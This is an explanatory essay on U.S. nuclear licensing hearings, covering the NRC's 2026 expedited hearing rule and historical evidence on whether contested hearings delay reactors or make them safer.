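Congress and the president then set deadlines that this sequence could not meet. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, required the NRC to work more efficiently overall and set a timetable for applications for combined licenses for reactors that use an already approved design at or next to an existing nuclear site. The NRC must finish its safety and environmental reviews within 18 months of docketing such an application, complete any hearings within 24 months, and make its final decision within 25.

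President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025, directed the NRC to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within one year on an application to keep an existing reactor running. It also directed the agency to adopt shorter deadlines for some types of reactor and to "streamline the public hearings process".

In March 2026 the NRC calculated that its existing hearing milestones, added together, would exceed the order's limits in most cases "by a significant margin". It proposed to shorten the hearings rather than ask for more time for contested cases, and gave the public until April 2 to comment.

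### The three tracks

The NRC published the final rule on November 3, 2026, under docket NRC-2025-1501. Each hearing notice must now include a "Standard Hearing Completion Date", which depends on the type of case.

The Standard track is for the most complex applications, such as a new reactor that doesn't use an approved design. The Focused track covers most license renewals and most changes that a plant's owner requests. The Expedited track covers simpler requests, including small increases in a reactor's power that the owner justifies by measuring its output more precisely.

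Gayed puts completion at 262, 217, and 147 to 162 days after the notice. The first two totals can be calculated from the separate steps if, as under the old rules, the company and staff still have 25 days to answer a petition and the petitioner has 7 days to reply.

| Step | Standard | Focused |
|---|---|---|
| Petitioner requests a hearing | 60 days | 45 days |
| Company and staff answer | 25 days | 25 days |
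| Petitioner replies | 7 days | 7 days |
| Board rules on the petition | 35 days | 30 days |
| Board decides the admitted contentions | 135 days | 110 days |
| **Total** | **262 days** | **217 days** |

On the Expedited track, a petitioner has only 30 days to request a hearing. If answers and replies take as long as on the other tracks, the board has 85 to 100 days to both rule on the petition and reach its decision.

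The neighbor's flood case would probably be Standard. She would know about four months after the notice whether the board had admitted her challenge, and the board would have to decide the case four and a half months after that. Boards can extend their deadlines only in "extraordinary circumstances". The decision in a Standard case that the NRC announced on the day the rule took effect would be due in late August 2027, so no one will know for some time whether boards keep to the schedule.

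Gayed also reports that most whole proceedings should take 11 to 13.5 months. The 262-day figure, just under nine months, is shorter because it stops at the board's decision on the initial contentions. It excludes appeals and any contentions filed later because of changes to the application or new information.

When the NRC designed the schedule in March, it wanted room for two complete, consecutive hearings within the executive order's limits. On the Standard timetable, a second round of answers, reply, ruling and decision would take another 202 days. If it began only when the first round ended, the case would finish on day 464, a little over 15 months after the notice. That fits within 18 months but is longer than 13.5. The reported range therefore seems to be based on a second round that overlaps with the first or moves faster, or to include extra months for an appeal. Gayed doesn't explain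 which. For someone deciding whether to hire an expert, a year or more is a safer guess for the whole dispute than the 262 days to a first decision.

The final rule also reduces the work within each stage. The staff no longer have to compile the hearing file, and the parties generally don't have to disclose internal text and voice messages. Oral hearings are no longer the default, so a board may decide the flood dispute from written testimony alone. A party now has 20 days instead of 25 to ask the Commission for review.

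Uranium enrichment plants also move to the simpler procedure. This is a bigger change than it looks, because the NRC's March proposal described them as the one exception to the view that informal hearings satisfy the Atomic Energy Act. The 2004 court decision may help the agency defend the change, since it held that the simpler procedure met the standard for a formal hearing.

### What the NRC dropped after March

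The NRC gave up its March plans to rule separately on standing and to demand more evidence in the first filings. To compensate, it added 10 to 20 days to several of the boards' deadlines. It had also proposed requiring groups to have a lawyer. Previously, a member or officer could speak for them.

The proposal drew 33 distinct comment submissions, and some of the resistance came from supporters of nuclear power. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors building more reactors, responded with *NRC Should Streamline Adjudications, not Shift the Burden*.

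Gayed reports that non-lawyers can still represent "themselves" under the final rule. A farmer can evidently argue her own case, but it is less clear whether a retired teacher can still argue one for the local river association. Many citizens' groups can't easily pay a lawyer for a year, so this could matter more to them than a few days' difference in a deadline.

The formal tests for admission stayed the same, as Gayed tells investors in describing the result as "a clock, not a higher wall", but a short deadline can still keep people out. On the Focused track, a resident has 45 days, down from the usual 60, to notice the announcement, find an expert, read an application that may run to thousands of pages and draft a contention that satisfies all six requirements.

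### Arguing before the staff have finished

The final rule kept the proposal's largest change, the early start of hearings. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said a hearing could now begin "within a matter of weeks" after a board admits a contention.

There is a good case for holding the hearing during the staff's review. A dispute about flood levels concerns the company's own analysis, which the company should be able to defend when it applies. If the neighbor is right, it is better to find out before the flood wall is built. The staff can also use what comes out at the hearing, whereas under the old sequence they had already reached their conclusions and were there to defend them. And the company no longer has to wait for the review to finish before the hearing can start.

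The objection is that intervenors must now argue before the staff has written its analysis. Under the old sequence, the neighbor could read the staff's safety report before her hydrologist testified. She knew which of the company's figures the staff had questioned, how the company had answered, and whether the staff accepted the answer. A volunteer group can't buy a review of that quality, which the NRC used to provide for free. Judge Cotter raised much the same concern in 1982.

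The NRC replied to Cotter that a safety hearing tests the application, not the staff's work. That still applies to a contention about the flood level. It applies less well to environmental contentions, because the law makes the agency responsible for the environmental review, and a board can hardly judge a review that the staff haven't written.

The final rule does allow the hearing to wait if the staff can't yet take a position on the contention, or if a party plans to ask the board to dismiss the contention or decide it without a hearing. The first exception should cover many environmental disputes. It also gives the staff considerable influence over timing, since they are the ones who know when they are ready.

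The NRC also answers that people can raise new contentions later. In March it said its deadlines would give parties reasonable time "to meaningfully raise" their disputes, and it built the second round into the schedule for this purpose. But it also proposed limits on that round, because a pending contention can in some cases hold up a license. A late contention would not count as pending until the board found good cause for the delay, meaning that the contention rested on new and materially different information. Once the first decision was due, a petitioner would also have to meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record. The agency wanted to allow only "critical issues" at that point.

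These limits could undo much of the benefit of a second round. In a Standard case, the first decision is due less than nine months after the notice, while the executive order allows up to 18 months for the whole review. So the staff could easily publish their safety report after the record has closed. Suppose the neighbor has lost by then, and the report reveals a weakness that she and her hydrologist missed in the flood model. If the model was in the application from the start, the company will say nothing about it is new. Gayed does not list the late-filing limits among the provisions the NRC dropped, so they probably survived in some form.

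Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*, a law firm's blog on nuclear regulation, says the final rule requires more effort early in a case but makes the case shorter and more predictable. That trade is attractive to a company that already has engineers and lawyers on the project. The neighbor also benefits from a quick answer, but she has to find her hydrologist months sooner and pay him to work without the staff's report.

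## Do the hearings delay reactors?

The 2026 deadlines grew out of a complaint, now at least 45 years old, that hearings delay licensing. In 1981 the NRC lawyer James Tourtellotte published an article on licensing litigation subtitled "Come on in, the Quagmire is Fine". He acknowledged that licensing delays had several causes, but argued that "the basic structure of the hearing process is a significant causal factor".

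The economists James Quirk and Katsuaki Terasawa put more of the blame on intervenors. In *Nuclear Regulation* (1981) they wrote that intervenors had forced delays and raised utilities' costs, and that "on average the presence of intervenors tends to lengthen the licensing process". Reactors that entered licensing in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to reach commercial operation, and a typical reactor that entered in 1968 took seven years and one month. They predicted more than 12 years for reactors that entered in 1970. The NRC history of its hearing standards relies on these figures and calls the hearings "undoubtedly one reason" for the delay.

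The complaint has changed little since then. When the NRC announced its final rule, Newsroom America reported that earlier hearings "often took years to complete". Orrick had made a similar complaint in March. Gayed tells his investors that the legal bills are modest and that the time matters more.

A company spends billions of dollars on a reactor before it earns anything from it, so an opponent can do the company great harm by delaying the reactor, even if the opponent's argument fails.

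### What the averages measure

Quirk and Terasawa's 12-year figure was a forecast of the time from the company's entry into licensing to the start of commercial operation. It includes the NRC staff's review and all of construction, not just the hearings.

The timing of the increase fits poorly with the charge that hearings caused it. The average rose by 16 months between the 1965 and 1968 reactors, then by almost five years between the 1968 and 1970 reactors. Yet applicants in all three years faced the same Section 189a and the same mandatory hearing on the construction permit. If hearings caused the jump, it was because more people used them. That is plausible, since organized opposition to nuclear power grew quickly around 1970, but much else happened to the same reactors.

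In a 1971 case about the first reactors at Calvert Cliffs, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC was not properly applying the new National Environmental Policy Act. The agency had to write environmental reviews for plants it was already considering, and licensing nearly stopped for more than a year. Opponents had challenged the AEC's rules in court rather than in a licensing hearing.

Companies were meanwhile ordering much larger reactors than they had built before, and they often began construction before finishing the design. After the oil shock of 1973, demand for electricity grew far more slowly than utilities had expected. They canceled more than a hundred reactors over the following years and had little reason to hurry with some of the others. High interest rates made reactors expensive to finance by the end of the decade. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC issued no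 new operating licenses for about a year and ordered changes to plants already under construction.

A reactor that entered licensing in 1970 would have been running by about 1977 if it had taken as long as the 1968 group. Reactors from 1970 that were still unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 were therefore already late, and the new safety requirements delayed them further.

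The claim about intervenors is also hard to test because opponents are more likely to contest a reactor that is near a city, on a doubtful site or owned by a struggling company, and such a reactor might have been slow anyway. To isolate the effect of a hearing, one would have to compare contested and uncontested plants of similar size, age and location, and establish when each would otherwise have been ready. Organized opponents have probably delayed some reactors, but the length of the delay can't be determined from an average of total time.

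### The dispute in Congress

By 1980 several plants were nearly finished, while the NRC was still learning from the Three Mile Island accident. The House Appropriations Committee demanded monthly reports on the agency's progress. It reminded the NRC that Congress had rejected a moratorium and had already decided that nuclear energy "can and should be developed".

The Commission raised the same concern in a 1981 policy statement, warning that "for the first time" the hearings on a number of operating licenses might outlast construction, at a cost that "could reach billions of dollars". It told boards to use their existing powers to keep cases moving and to limit the written questions that parties sent each other, which it thought particularly burdened NRC staff. Boards could consider an intervenor's circumstances, but having less money or time than others would not excuse any party from its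 obligations in the hearing.

This charge is more serious than the one about averages, because a finished plant that sits idle earns nothing while its owner keeps paying interest. If a company borrowed $5 billion at 8 percent to build the plant, each idle year costs it $400 million in interest, or a little over $1 million a day.

But the Commission's phrase "for the first time" also weakens the older argument. If the problem was new in 1981, hearings on operating licenses had not usually kept finished plants idle during the 1970s, when most of the lengthening took place. Hearings on construction permits could still have delayed the start of work.

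The House Committee on Government Operations made the opposing case the same year in a report called *Licensing Speedup, Safety Delay*. The NRC history cites it only as evidence that members of Congress worried about idle plants, but the report's title suggests the opposite danger, that an agency rushing to issue licenses will delay its safety work.

The Appropriations Committee's instructions support that view. The committee directed the NRC to finish the high-priority work on the lessons of Three Mile Island so that the agency could consider the pending applications. The applicants were waiting for the NRC to decide what it would require of a safe plant, and shorter hearings would not have settled that.

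### When a hearing holds something up

A hearing delays a reactor only if the company could otherwise have started building or running it sooner. Suppose the NRC staff finish reviewing the reactor near our neighbor's home in month 18, and the board rejects her flood contention in month 24. If the company had its money and contractors ready in month 18, her challenge delayed the reactor by six months. If the company can't raise the money until month 30, her challenge cost it legal fees but didn't delay the reactor.

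Whether hearings delay a reactor also depends heavily on the kind of license. For a new reactor, the law can require the NRC to complete a contested hearing before it issues the license. Critics have a strong case here, because under the old rules the evidentiary hearing came last, and a company that had everything else ready had to wait for it. But the NRC itself chose this sequence, and the final rule mostly abandons it.

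License renewals are different. If a company applies at least five years before its license expires, the old license stays in force until the NRC decides. Indian Point, north of New York City, is the extreme example. Its owner applied in 2007, New York State and others contested the application, and the NRC did not renew the licenses until 2018. The original license for one reactor had passed its expiry date in 2013, and the reactor simply kept running. Measured by length, this was one of the worst cases in the agency's history, yet the wait for a decision did not take the plant off the grid. (The owner later closed it under a settlement with the state.)

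Hearings are even less likely to delay changes to existing licenses. According to the NRC's March proposal, few people challenge these changes, and many can take effect while a hearing is pending.

People other than intervenors also make hearings long. In the same proposal, the NRC acknowledged that it had "frequently granted extensions" for ordinary reasons, such as the complexity of an application or a lawyer's commitments in another case. Companies revise their applications during the review, and opponents then file new contentions about the revisions, as happened with the Long Mott reactors in Texas.

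Intervenors can also obstruct licensing deliberately, and the NRC proposed limits on late contentions partly to prevent this. The agency expected critical issues to arise late only "in rare instances", so it thought most delays from late filings would have little justification.

### Seabrook and Shoreham

The right to a hearing had little to do with the longest delay at either of the two Northeastern plants that have become the standard examples of what opponents can do to a reactor.

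The NRC issued construction permits for two reactors at Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, in 1976. Local groups fought the cooling system, which would draw in seawater through tunnels and return it warm. They challenged it before the NRC, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the courts. The NRC halted construction twice, in 1977 and 1978, while the EPA decided whether the company could use the tunnels. The stoppages lasted months, and it is fair to attribute them to the intervenors. The company later ran short of money and abandoned the second reactor.

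Seabrook's first reactor was finished in 1986 but waited more than three and a half years for a full-power license. Since 1980 the NRC had required plans for evacuating people within about ten miles of a reactor, and the Massachusetts border was only about two miles from Seabrook. In September 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster, Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit plans for the Massachusetts towns. The plant's main owner went bankrupt in January 1988. By then the NRC had changed its rules so that a company could offer its own emergency plan, but it did not issue the license until March 1990.

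The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island never entered commercial service. The Long Island Lighting Company applied for a permit in 1968 and received it in 1973, after a long hearing in which local opponents fought the application. That hearing may well have postponed construction. The company then took about a decade to build the plant.

In February 1983 Suffolk County decided that the area could not be evacuated safely and declined to take part in emergency planning. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county. That August a crankshaft broke in one of the plant's emergency diesel generators during a test, so for a time the company could not have run the reactor even with the county's help. The company eventually received permission for low-power tests. In 1989 it agreed with the state to close the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion. The NRC granted a full-power license after that agreement.

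Only part of this delay came from Suffolk County and New York State acting as intervenors in the NRC's proceedings. Boards spent years hearing disputes over the emergency plans, which added to the wait. But the county's power came from its control of its police and roads, which it could have withheld without ever filing a contention. If the hearings had been abolished in 1983, the company would still have had the same evacuation to plan and nobody to direct the traffic. The neighbor with a flood contention has no such veto and can only try to persuade three judges.

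### The licenses since 2012

A combined license moves the main hearing to before the company spends billions on construction. The NRC says it has granted eight combined license applications for large reactors and held an evidentiary hearing on four of them. The dates in these cases are better evidence than the old averages of whether hearings delay reactors.

| Project | Board's decision after the hearing | License issued |
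|---|---|---|
| Levy, Florida | March 2013 | October 2016 |
| South Texas | April 2014 | February 2016 |
| Fermi 3, Michigan | May 2014 | May 2015 |
| Turkey Point, Florida | July 2017 | April 2018 |

At Levy, South Texas and Fermi, the board had ruled about a year or more before the NRC issued the license, so the evidentiary hearing was not holding up the license at the end. Turkey Point supports the critics better, because the staff had completed their safety and environmental reviews in 2016 and the board heard the dispute the following spring. The hearing may have delayed the license by some months, although a mandatory hearing still had to follow.

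None of these companies has built its reactors. Natural gas had become cheap and demand for electricity was flat. Levy's owner canceled its construction contract in 2013, three years before receiving the license.

Only two of the eight projects broke ground, Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina. Neither had an evidentiary hearing on its combined license, though Vogtle had had one on an earlier permit for the site. Both received their licenses in early 2012. Summer's owners abandoned the project in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Vogtle's two reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, around seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion. The two projects' troubles included unfinished designs, badly made components and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, which designed the reactors.

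The sample is only eight projects, and it leaves out any company that never applied because it feared a hearing. Still, the two projects that went ahead without an evidentiary hearing were among the most delayed in the world, for reasons that arose after licensing.

The 1981 problem could return in a new form. TerraPower and Long Mott Energy applied for construction permits rather than combined licenses, so opponents can ask for a second hearing when the plant is nearly built and delay costs the most. The earlier start under the final rule should help, provided each company applies for its operating license well before it finishes construction.

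### What a contested case costs

The NRC's estimates for the 2026 rule deal more with legal costs than with delay. The agency expects 15 proceedings a year to draw a hearing request, and it expects boards to admit a challenge in nine of them (60 percent) and hold an evidentiary hearing in five.

The 60 percent figure is better supported than the others. In its March proposal, the NRC based the same figure on the previous 20 years of cases, but called the 15 a "rough estimate" that depended on how many companies apply. The mix of cases also matters, because nearly every application for an early site permit or a combined license for a large reactor drew a hearing request.

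According to Gayed, the final rule estimates that all sides together spend $59.9 million a year under the old procedures and would spend $46.5 million under the new ones. At 15 proceedings a year, that is about $4 million per proceeding under the old procedures and $3.1 million under the new ones. The March proposal gave a slightly lower total for the old procedures, $56.7 million, but it breaks down the spending.

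| Who does the work | Hours per proceeding | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 3,925 | $459 | $1.80 million |
| Judges, appeals lawyers and support staff | 4,700 | $158 | $0.74 million |
| NRC staff, as a party | 4,150 | $158 | $0.66 million |
| Petitioner | 1,950 | $296 | $0.58 million |
| **Total** | **14,725** | | **$3.78 million** |

These numbers are less exact than they look. The NRC had no data on what companies or petitioners spend. It assumed that a company works nearly as many hours as the agency's staff, and that a petitioner works about half as many as the company. It also had little information about the judges' time. The NRC based only the staff's hours on internal records, which it described as limited, so more than four-fifths of the total rests on assumed hours.

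The average also combines petitions that boards reject within months with cases that go to a decision on the evidence, which must cost far more than $4 million. In estimating the petitioner's share, the NRC priced the time of a citizens' group's own officers at a wage, even though some of them may work for nothing, so nobody is billed for that amount.

The estimate's largest omission is the cost of waiting. It covers the hours people spend on a case, but not the interest a company pays or the electricity sales it loses. For the $5 billion plant standing idle, four days of interest would exceed the average cost of an entire contested proceeding. A company that has spent only $200 million on design, at the same 8 percent, would pay about $12 million in interest over nine months. The same hearing can therefore cost a company far more if it delays a finished plant than if it takes place during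 design. The estimate also omits the value of catching mistakes through a hearing.

Making it harder for opponents to join a hearing may not be the best way to save companies time. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm with more than 60 years of experience in these cases, supported faster licensing but warned that the March proposal could have "unintended and potentially counterproductive outcomes". The proposal would have made both sides argue more of the merits at the start, which the NRC admitted would add work at that stage. The NRC expected the proposal to save a company 625 hours per proceeding. The final rule dropped the requirement, and the forecast saving rose to 900 hours.

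## Do the hearings make reactors safer?

Many critics think contested hearings catch very few mistakes. NRC staff have already reviewed the whole application, so the judges repeat a small part of that review. Contentions often succeed or fail on paperwork, as when the Long Mott board admitted a dispute about financing and rejected one about overheating fuel. Boards almost never refuse a license.

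The complaint that boards rarely refuse licenses is accurate. The first board to refuse an operating license did so in January 1984, and it reversed itself nine months later. The NRC issued all four combined licenses that went through an evidentiary hearing. In 2012 a board ruled against another project, a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs, but only because a French company owned it.

License refusals are a poor measure of whether hearings improve safety, though, because a company that is losing an argument can redo its analysis or change its design before the board rules, and then get its license. Better measures are whether hearings uncover defects, whether the prospect of a hearing makes companies and NRC staff more careful, and whether hearings lead the agency to correct its own rules.

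### Finding defects

Intervenors had an apparent success at the Byron plant near Rockford, Illinois. The Rockford League of Women Voters and other local groups argued, among other things, that Commonwealth Edison had not made sure its contractors built the plant properly. On January 13, 1984, the board agreed and denied the license. The company had won the other seven issues, according to an NRC (1984) staff filing.

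The contractors employed inspectors to examine welds, wiring and pipes, but their records did not show that all these inspectors were qualified. An unqualified inspector might have passed a bad weld. The board worried most about the electrical and piping contractors, because the company was not rechecking all of their work.

An NRC inspection in early 1982, not the League, uncovered this problem, according to the appeal board's decision enclosed in Fitzgerald (1985), *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*, an NRC lawyer's memo to the commissioners. The inspection team found no serious construction defects, but it found poor records and weak standards for certifying inspectors. In response, the company had qualified people recheck the first 90 days of work by a sample of the inspectors. An inspector passed if the second check agreed with at least 95 percent of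 his decisions on matters such as dimensions and at least 90 percent of his judgments about how welds looked.

The board had seen only a preliminary report on this program when it denied the license. The appeal board agreed that the company had not yet earned a license, but said the judges should have waited for the final results, and ordered another hearing. At the new hearing, the company reported that every sampled inspector from the two contractors and a testing laboratory had passed on dimensions and similar matters, but five had failed at first on welds. The company then rechecked more of the laboratory's work and tested substitutes for inspectors who had done no later work. Only one inspector failed a second time, so the company rechecked all of his work that it could still reach.

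The firm that designed the plant judged that none of the faults affected safety. The intervenors said an independent firm should have made that judgment, but they gave only one example of bias, which the judges found was a misunderstanding. The company repaired every fault that exceeded the limits in the engineering code for pressure equipment, and repaired or accepted the rest. The board authorized the license in October 1984.

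A League representative later told the board that the League's lawyer had exposed "serious quality assurance deficiencies that would not have been litigated otherwise", according to an NRC transcript. That is probably true, but NRC inspectors had already found the deficiencies and the company was already rechecking the work. The hearing stopped the NRC from issuing a license while an important question was still open, and it made the company explain under oath what it had done about the faults. The NRC also raised Byron's quality assurance rating in a performance review (NRC, 1984), but most of the period reviewed, January 1983 to April 1984, came before the denial, so the denial can't explain much of the improvement.

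Comanche Peak, a plant southwest of Fort Worth, is better evidence that intervenors can find defects. In 1982 a small citizens' group led by Juanita Ellis presented testimony from Mark Walsh and Jack Doyle, two engineers who had worked on the plant's pipe supports and said many of them were badly designed. NRC inspectors investigated the complaints and largely dismissed them, but in December 1983 the board ruled that the company had failed to show that its system for catching design errors worked.

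The company later reanalyzed the plant's piping and modified or replaced thousands of supports. NRC inspectors found many other problems at Comanche Peak in the following years, so the hearing didn't cause all of this work. But the intervenors had raised a problem with the pipe supports that the staff had been ready to accept. They had help from two engineers who used to work at the plant, and few groups have help like that.

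### Working more carefully

Judge Cotter defended hearings mainly for their effect on companies and NRC staff, rather than for what intervenors discover. In a May 1981 memo to Commissioner John Ahearne, he argued that both groups prepare their reports more carefully when they know the public will examine them. He also argued that preparing for a hearing makes people rethink their conclusions, and that experts form better opinions when they have to put them in writing and answer detailed questions about them. He added that the staff had learned from two decades of board decisions on technical questions.

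An NRC appeal board said in 1974, in a case about the River Bend plant in Louisiana, that intervenors had been the first to raise many of the substantial safety and environmental issues that boards had examined.

Cotter and the appeal judges knew the hearings well, but they had reason to think their own work useful, and neither supported that view with counts. Cotter's argument is still plausible, and the effect is sometimes visible. At Long Mott, for example, the company filed a schedule for its fuel tests after opponents complained.

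The prospect of hostile questions did not prevent design errors at the Diablo Canyon plant on the California coast. Opponents spent years disputing whether the plant could survive an earthquake on a fault a few miles offshore. An appeal board approved the earthquake design in 1981, and that September the NRC issued a license for low-power tests. Within days, an engineer at the company found that designers had used the wrong drawing, a mirror image of the real layout, to calculate how an earthquake would shake equipment in the first reactor. The NRC suspended the license, and reviewers found many more errors. The judges had studied the geology and engineering theory at length, but nobody at the hearing had checked which drawing the designers used.

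The same opponents also tried to get a hearing on how well the company had built the plant. They asked the NRC to reopen the record in 1977 and twice more later, and it refused each time. The appeals court in Washington upheld the refusals at the end of 1984. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the decision, *Deukmejian v. NRC*, the court held that the first request came too late and that the group's failure to find a lawyer and experts was no excuse. The court also found that the NRC had reason to give the evidence in the second request little weight, and that the company had already corrected some of the defects it described. It found that the third request did not show that the whole quality program had failed.

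These seven years of argument over construction quality seem to have changed nothing at the plant. The court accepted that the piping design had contained real deficiencies, but a peer review group's recommendations, rather than the hearing, had led to the repairs. This doesn't refute Cotter, since the company might have made even more mistakes if it had not expected a hearing. But it suggests that hearings improve the analysis a company presents more than they improve the routine work nobody thinks to ask about.

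### Correcting the rules

A licensing board has to accept the agency's regulations, so the neighbor from the earlier sections normally can't argue in a case about one reactor that a safety rule is too weak. In 1971 opponents of several plants raised the same objection to the AEC's rules on emergency cooling, and the agency moved the dispute into a single national hearing.

If a large pipe breaks, a water-cooled reactor can lose its cooling water within seconds. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat. The emergency core cooling system has to flood the core before the metal tubes around the fuel become hot enough to burst or crumble. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water ran out through the break instead.

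The AEC issued interim criteria in June 1971, effective immediately, which included a temperature limit of 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit for the fuel tubes. The agency explained that new research had produced a lot of information that earlier reviewers did not have (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). Its critics said the criteria rested on presumptions and beliefs, and showed how keen the AEC was to promote nuclear power (Environmental Law Reporter, 1973).

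The hearing began in January 1972. It was held to make a rule, not to license a reactor, but it worked much like a contested case, with witnesses and cross-examination. Ford and Kendall (1974), who helped run the opponents' case, list the participants: the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utilities, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The Union of Concerned Scientists gave the coalition its technical expertise. The hearing took up 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

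The citizens' groups argued that too little experimental evidence supported the computer models that companies used to predict temperatures. They used cross-examination and the AEC's internal documents to show that some of the agency's own laboratory experts had similar doubts. In December 1973 the AEC announced stricter criteria. It lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees, restricted how much of the tubes' metal could oxidize, and told companies which cautious assumptions to use in their calculations.

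The opponents wanted more, and some had asked the AEC to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power. The AEC refused, and a court upheld that refusal in 1975, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975).

The hearing may not deserve all the credit for the new rule. The Idaho tests had raised the problem before any citizens' group became involved. The agency's outside advisers also examined it separately, and a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1973) mentions the committee's January 1972 report on the interim criteria. So the AEC might have tightened the criteria anyway. But it had put the interim criteria into force before holding any hearing, and its experts' doubts came fully into the open only under hostile questioning. This case is the best evidence that opponents can improve a safety rule, and the new rule applied to every water-cooled reactor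 in the country.

The rule's effect on safety is less certain. In later tests in a larger experimental reactor, the fuel stayed cooler than calculated, and in 1988 the NRC allowed companies to use more realistic assumptions. At Three Mile Island, the water escaped gradually through a stuck valve, not suddenly from a broken pipe. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misunderstood the situation and turned it down.

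### San Onofre

The dispute at San Onofre, on the coast of southern California, was about making the NRC apply its existing rules. Between 2009 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in both working reactors. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them, so a broken tube can let radioactivity escape. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes, 377 more than the old model, and held them in place differently. The company decided that this was a like-for-like replacement, so it didn't ask the NRC to amend its license for the new design. As a result, the public had no opportunity to request a hearing on the design.

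On January 31, 2012, a tube in Unit 3 began to leak, and the operators shut the reactor down. The tubes had been vibrating and wearing against each other in a way no one had seen before in generators of this type. Eight tubes later failed pressure tests. In March the NRC staff confirmed in a letter what the company had agreed to do before restarting either reactor.

In June the environmental group Friends of the Earth asked for a hearing. It argued that the staff and the company were in effect amending the license, so Section 189a gave the public a right to contest the restart. The company proposed to run Unit 2, the less damaged reactor, at 70 percent power for about five months.

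The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2013), issued on May 13, sided with Friends of the Earth for three reasons. The license required the tubes to stay sound at every power level up to 100 percent, but the company was relying on a limit of 70 percent. The plant's safety analysis had assumed that this kind of vibration would not happen. Running the reactor to test the company's theory of the vibration would also be an experiment that needed the NRC's permission.

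Edison closed both reactors less than four weeks later. Ted Craver, the head of its parent company, told reporters that the ruling was the "definitive" event (Davis, 2013, *SONGS to retire, decommission*, American Nuclear Society blog). Southern California Edison's (2013) announcement said that further proceedings and appeals could cause more than a year of delay, during which it would keep paying to keep the plant ready and replace its electricity.

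Other facts in Davis suggest that the ruling was the last of several reasons to close the plant. The company had already planned never to run Unit 3 again. It estimated that by the end of 2013, restarting Unit 2 would no longer be the cheapest option. It couldn't recover the cost of another set of generators in the nine years left on the license. Its executives also had a motive to blame the regulators, since they hoped to recover some of the company's losses from customers. The underlying cause was that the replacement generators wore out in less than two years, when the originals had lasted nearly thirty.

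The closure removed any danger from restarting the reactor, but no one established how great that danger was. Friends of the Earth had not found the worn tubes, and the board held no evidentiary hearing on whether 70 percent power would be safe. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2013) vacated the ruling because the closure had made the case moot, and the commissioners took no position on whether the board had been right.

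A hearing before the company installed the generators might have done more good, but an intervenor's expert would have had to predict a kind of wear that the industry had never seen in such generators. Mitsubishi, the manufacturer, had checked the tubes only for vibration in a different direction from the one that caused this wear.

### What researchers and the Three Mile Island inquiries concluded

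Steven Ebbin, a political scientist, and Raphael Kasper, a physicist, published an early study of the hearings in 1974. They interviewed more than 100 people and attended 48 days of hearings. They focused on the construction permit for the Midland plant in Michigan, the operating license for Vermont Yankee, and the core cooling hearing.

Ebbin and Kasper called the hearing process a failure in their book *Citizens Groups and the Nuclear Power Controversy*, according to Duffey's review. Citizens and their lawyers knew too little about the technology, and even the scientists on their side lacked data. The process also favored the company, which could pass its legal costs on to electricity customers. Ebbin and Kasper recommended more hearings on problems common to many plants, government-funded centers to assess plants independently, and a requirement that applicants fund intervenors.

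In Duffey's account, intervenors' evidence led to some changes in the plants but mostly lengthened the proceedings. Duffey, a nuclear engineer who had worked for the AEC's safeguards committee, may have stressed the delay more than Ebbin and Kasper did. Three disputes from the most heated years are also a small sample. The AEC announced its stricter cooling criteria only about three months before the book came out, too late for the book to cover their effects.

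Cohen's larger study, *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979), was more favorable to intervenors. She examined licensing cases from 1966 to 1978 and found that opponents' attempts to delay licenses through procedural maneuvers mostly failed. Licensing took longer mainly because the staff were dealing with important safety and environmental questions, and she warned that faster procedures might therefore threaten safety.

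Intervenors took part in many of the cases with the longest delays. Cohen's findings suggest that these cases involved real problems, but they don't establish that the intervenors revealed them. Intervenors may have chosen plants that the staff would have worried about anyway. Her main results also concern how long licensing took, not the changes companies made to their plants.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, two major inquiries criticized the hearings, but neither wanted to abolish them. President Carter's commission, chaired by John Kemeny, thought the same staff should not negotiate with a company in private and then appear at the hearing on its application. It proposed a separate office of hearing counsel, which would stay out of the negotiations and make sure hearings dealt with vital safety issues. It also wanted the agency to stop reviewing the same questions at several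 stages of licensing.

The lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, who led the NRC's own inquiry, was harsher. His report said that if licensing was supposed to give the public a forum for resolving all the safety issues at a plant, it was "a sham". He recommended an office of public counsel to help intervenors.

The hearing on the reactor that melted supports the findings of both inquiries. Intervenors had argued about the risk of an aircraft crash and that the evacuation plans would not work. The board rejected the evacuation claim in 1977. During the accident, officials had to improvise plans for a far larger area than the existing ones covered, so the intervenors had identified a real weakness that the hearing did nothing to correct.

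The intervenors at Three Mile Island had not raised the failure that damaged the reactor. In September 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The manufacturer and the NRC knew about that incident but did not clearly warn other plants. A citizens' group in Pennsylvania had little chance of learning about it.

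### Why the question is hard to settle

There seems to be no later count of how many hearings led to a safer design, a repair or a better rule. Even a careful count would miss much of what hearings may do. If an engineer checks a calculation twice because she expects to defend it in front of three judges, the result looks like any other correct calculation. There is also no control group, because private companies building reactors in the United States have always had to expect that someone might ask for a hearing.

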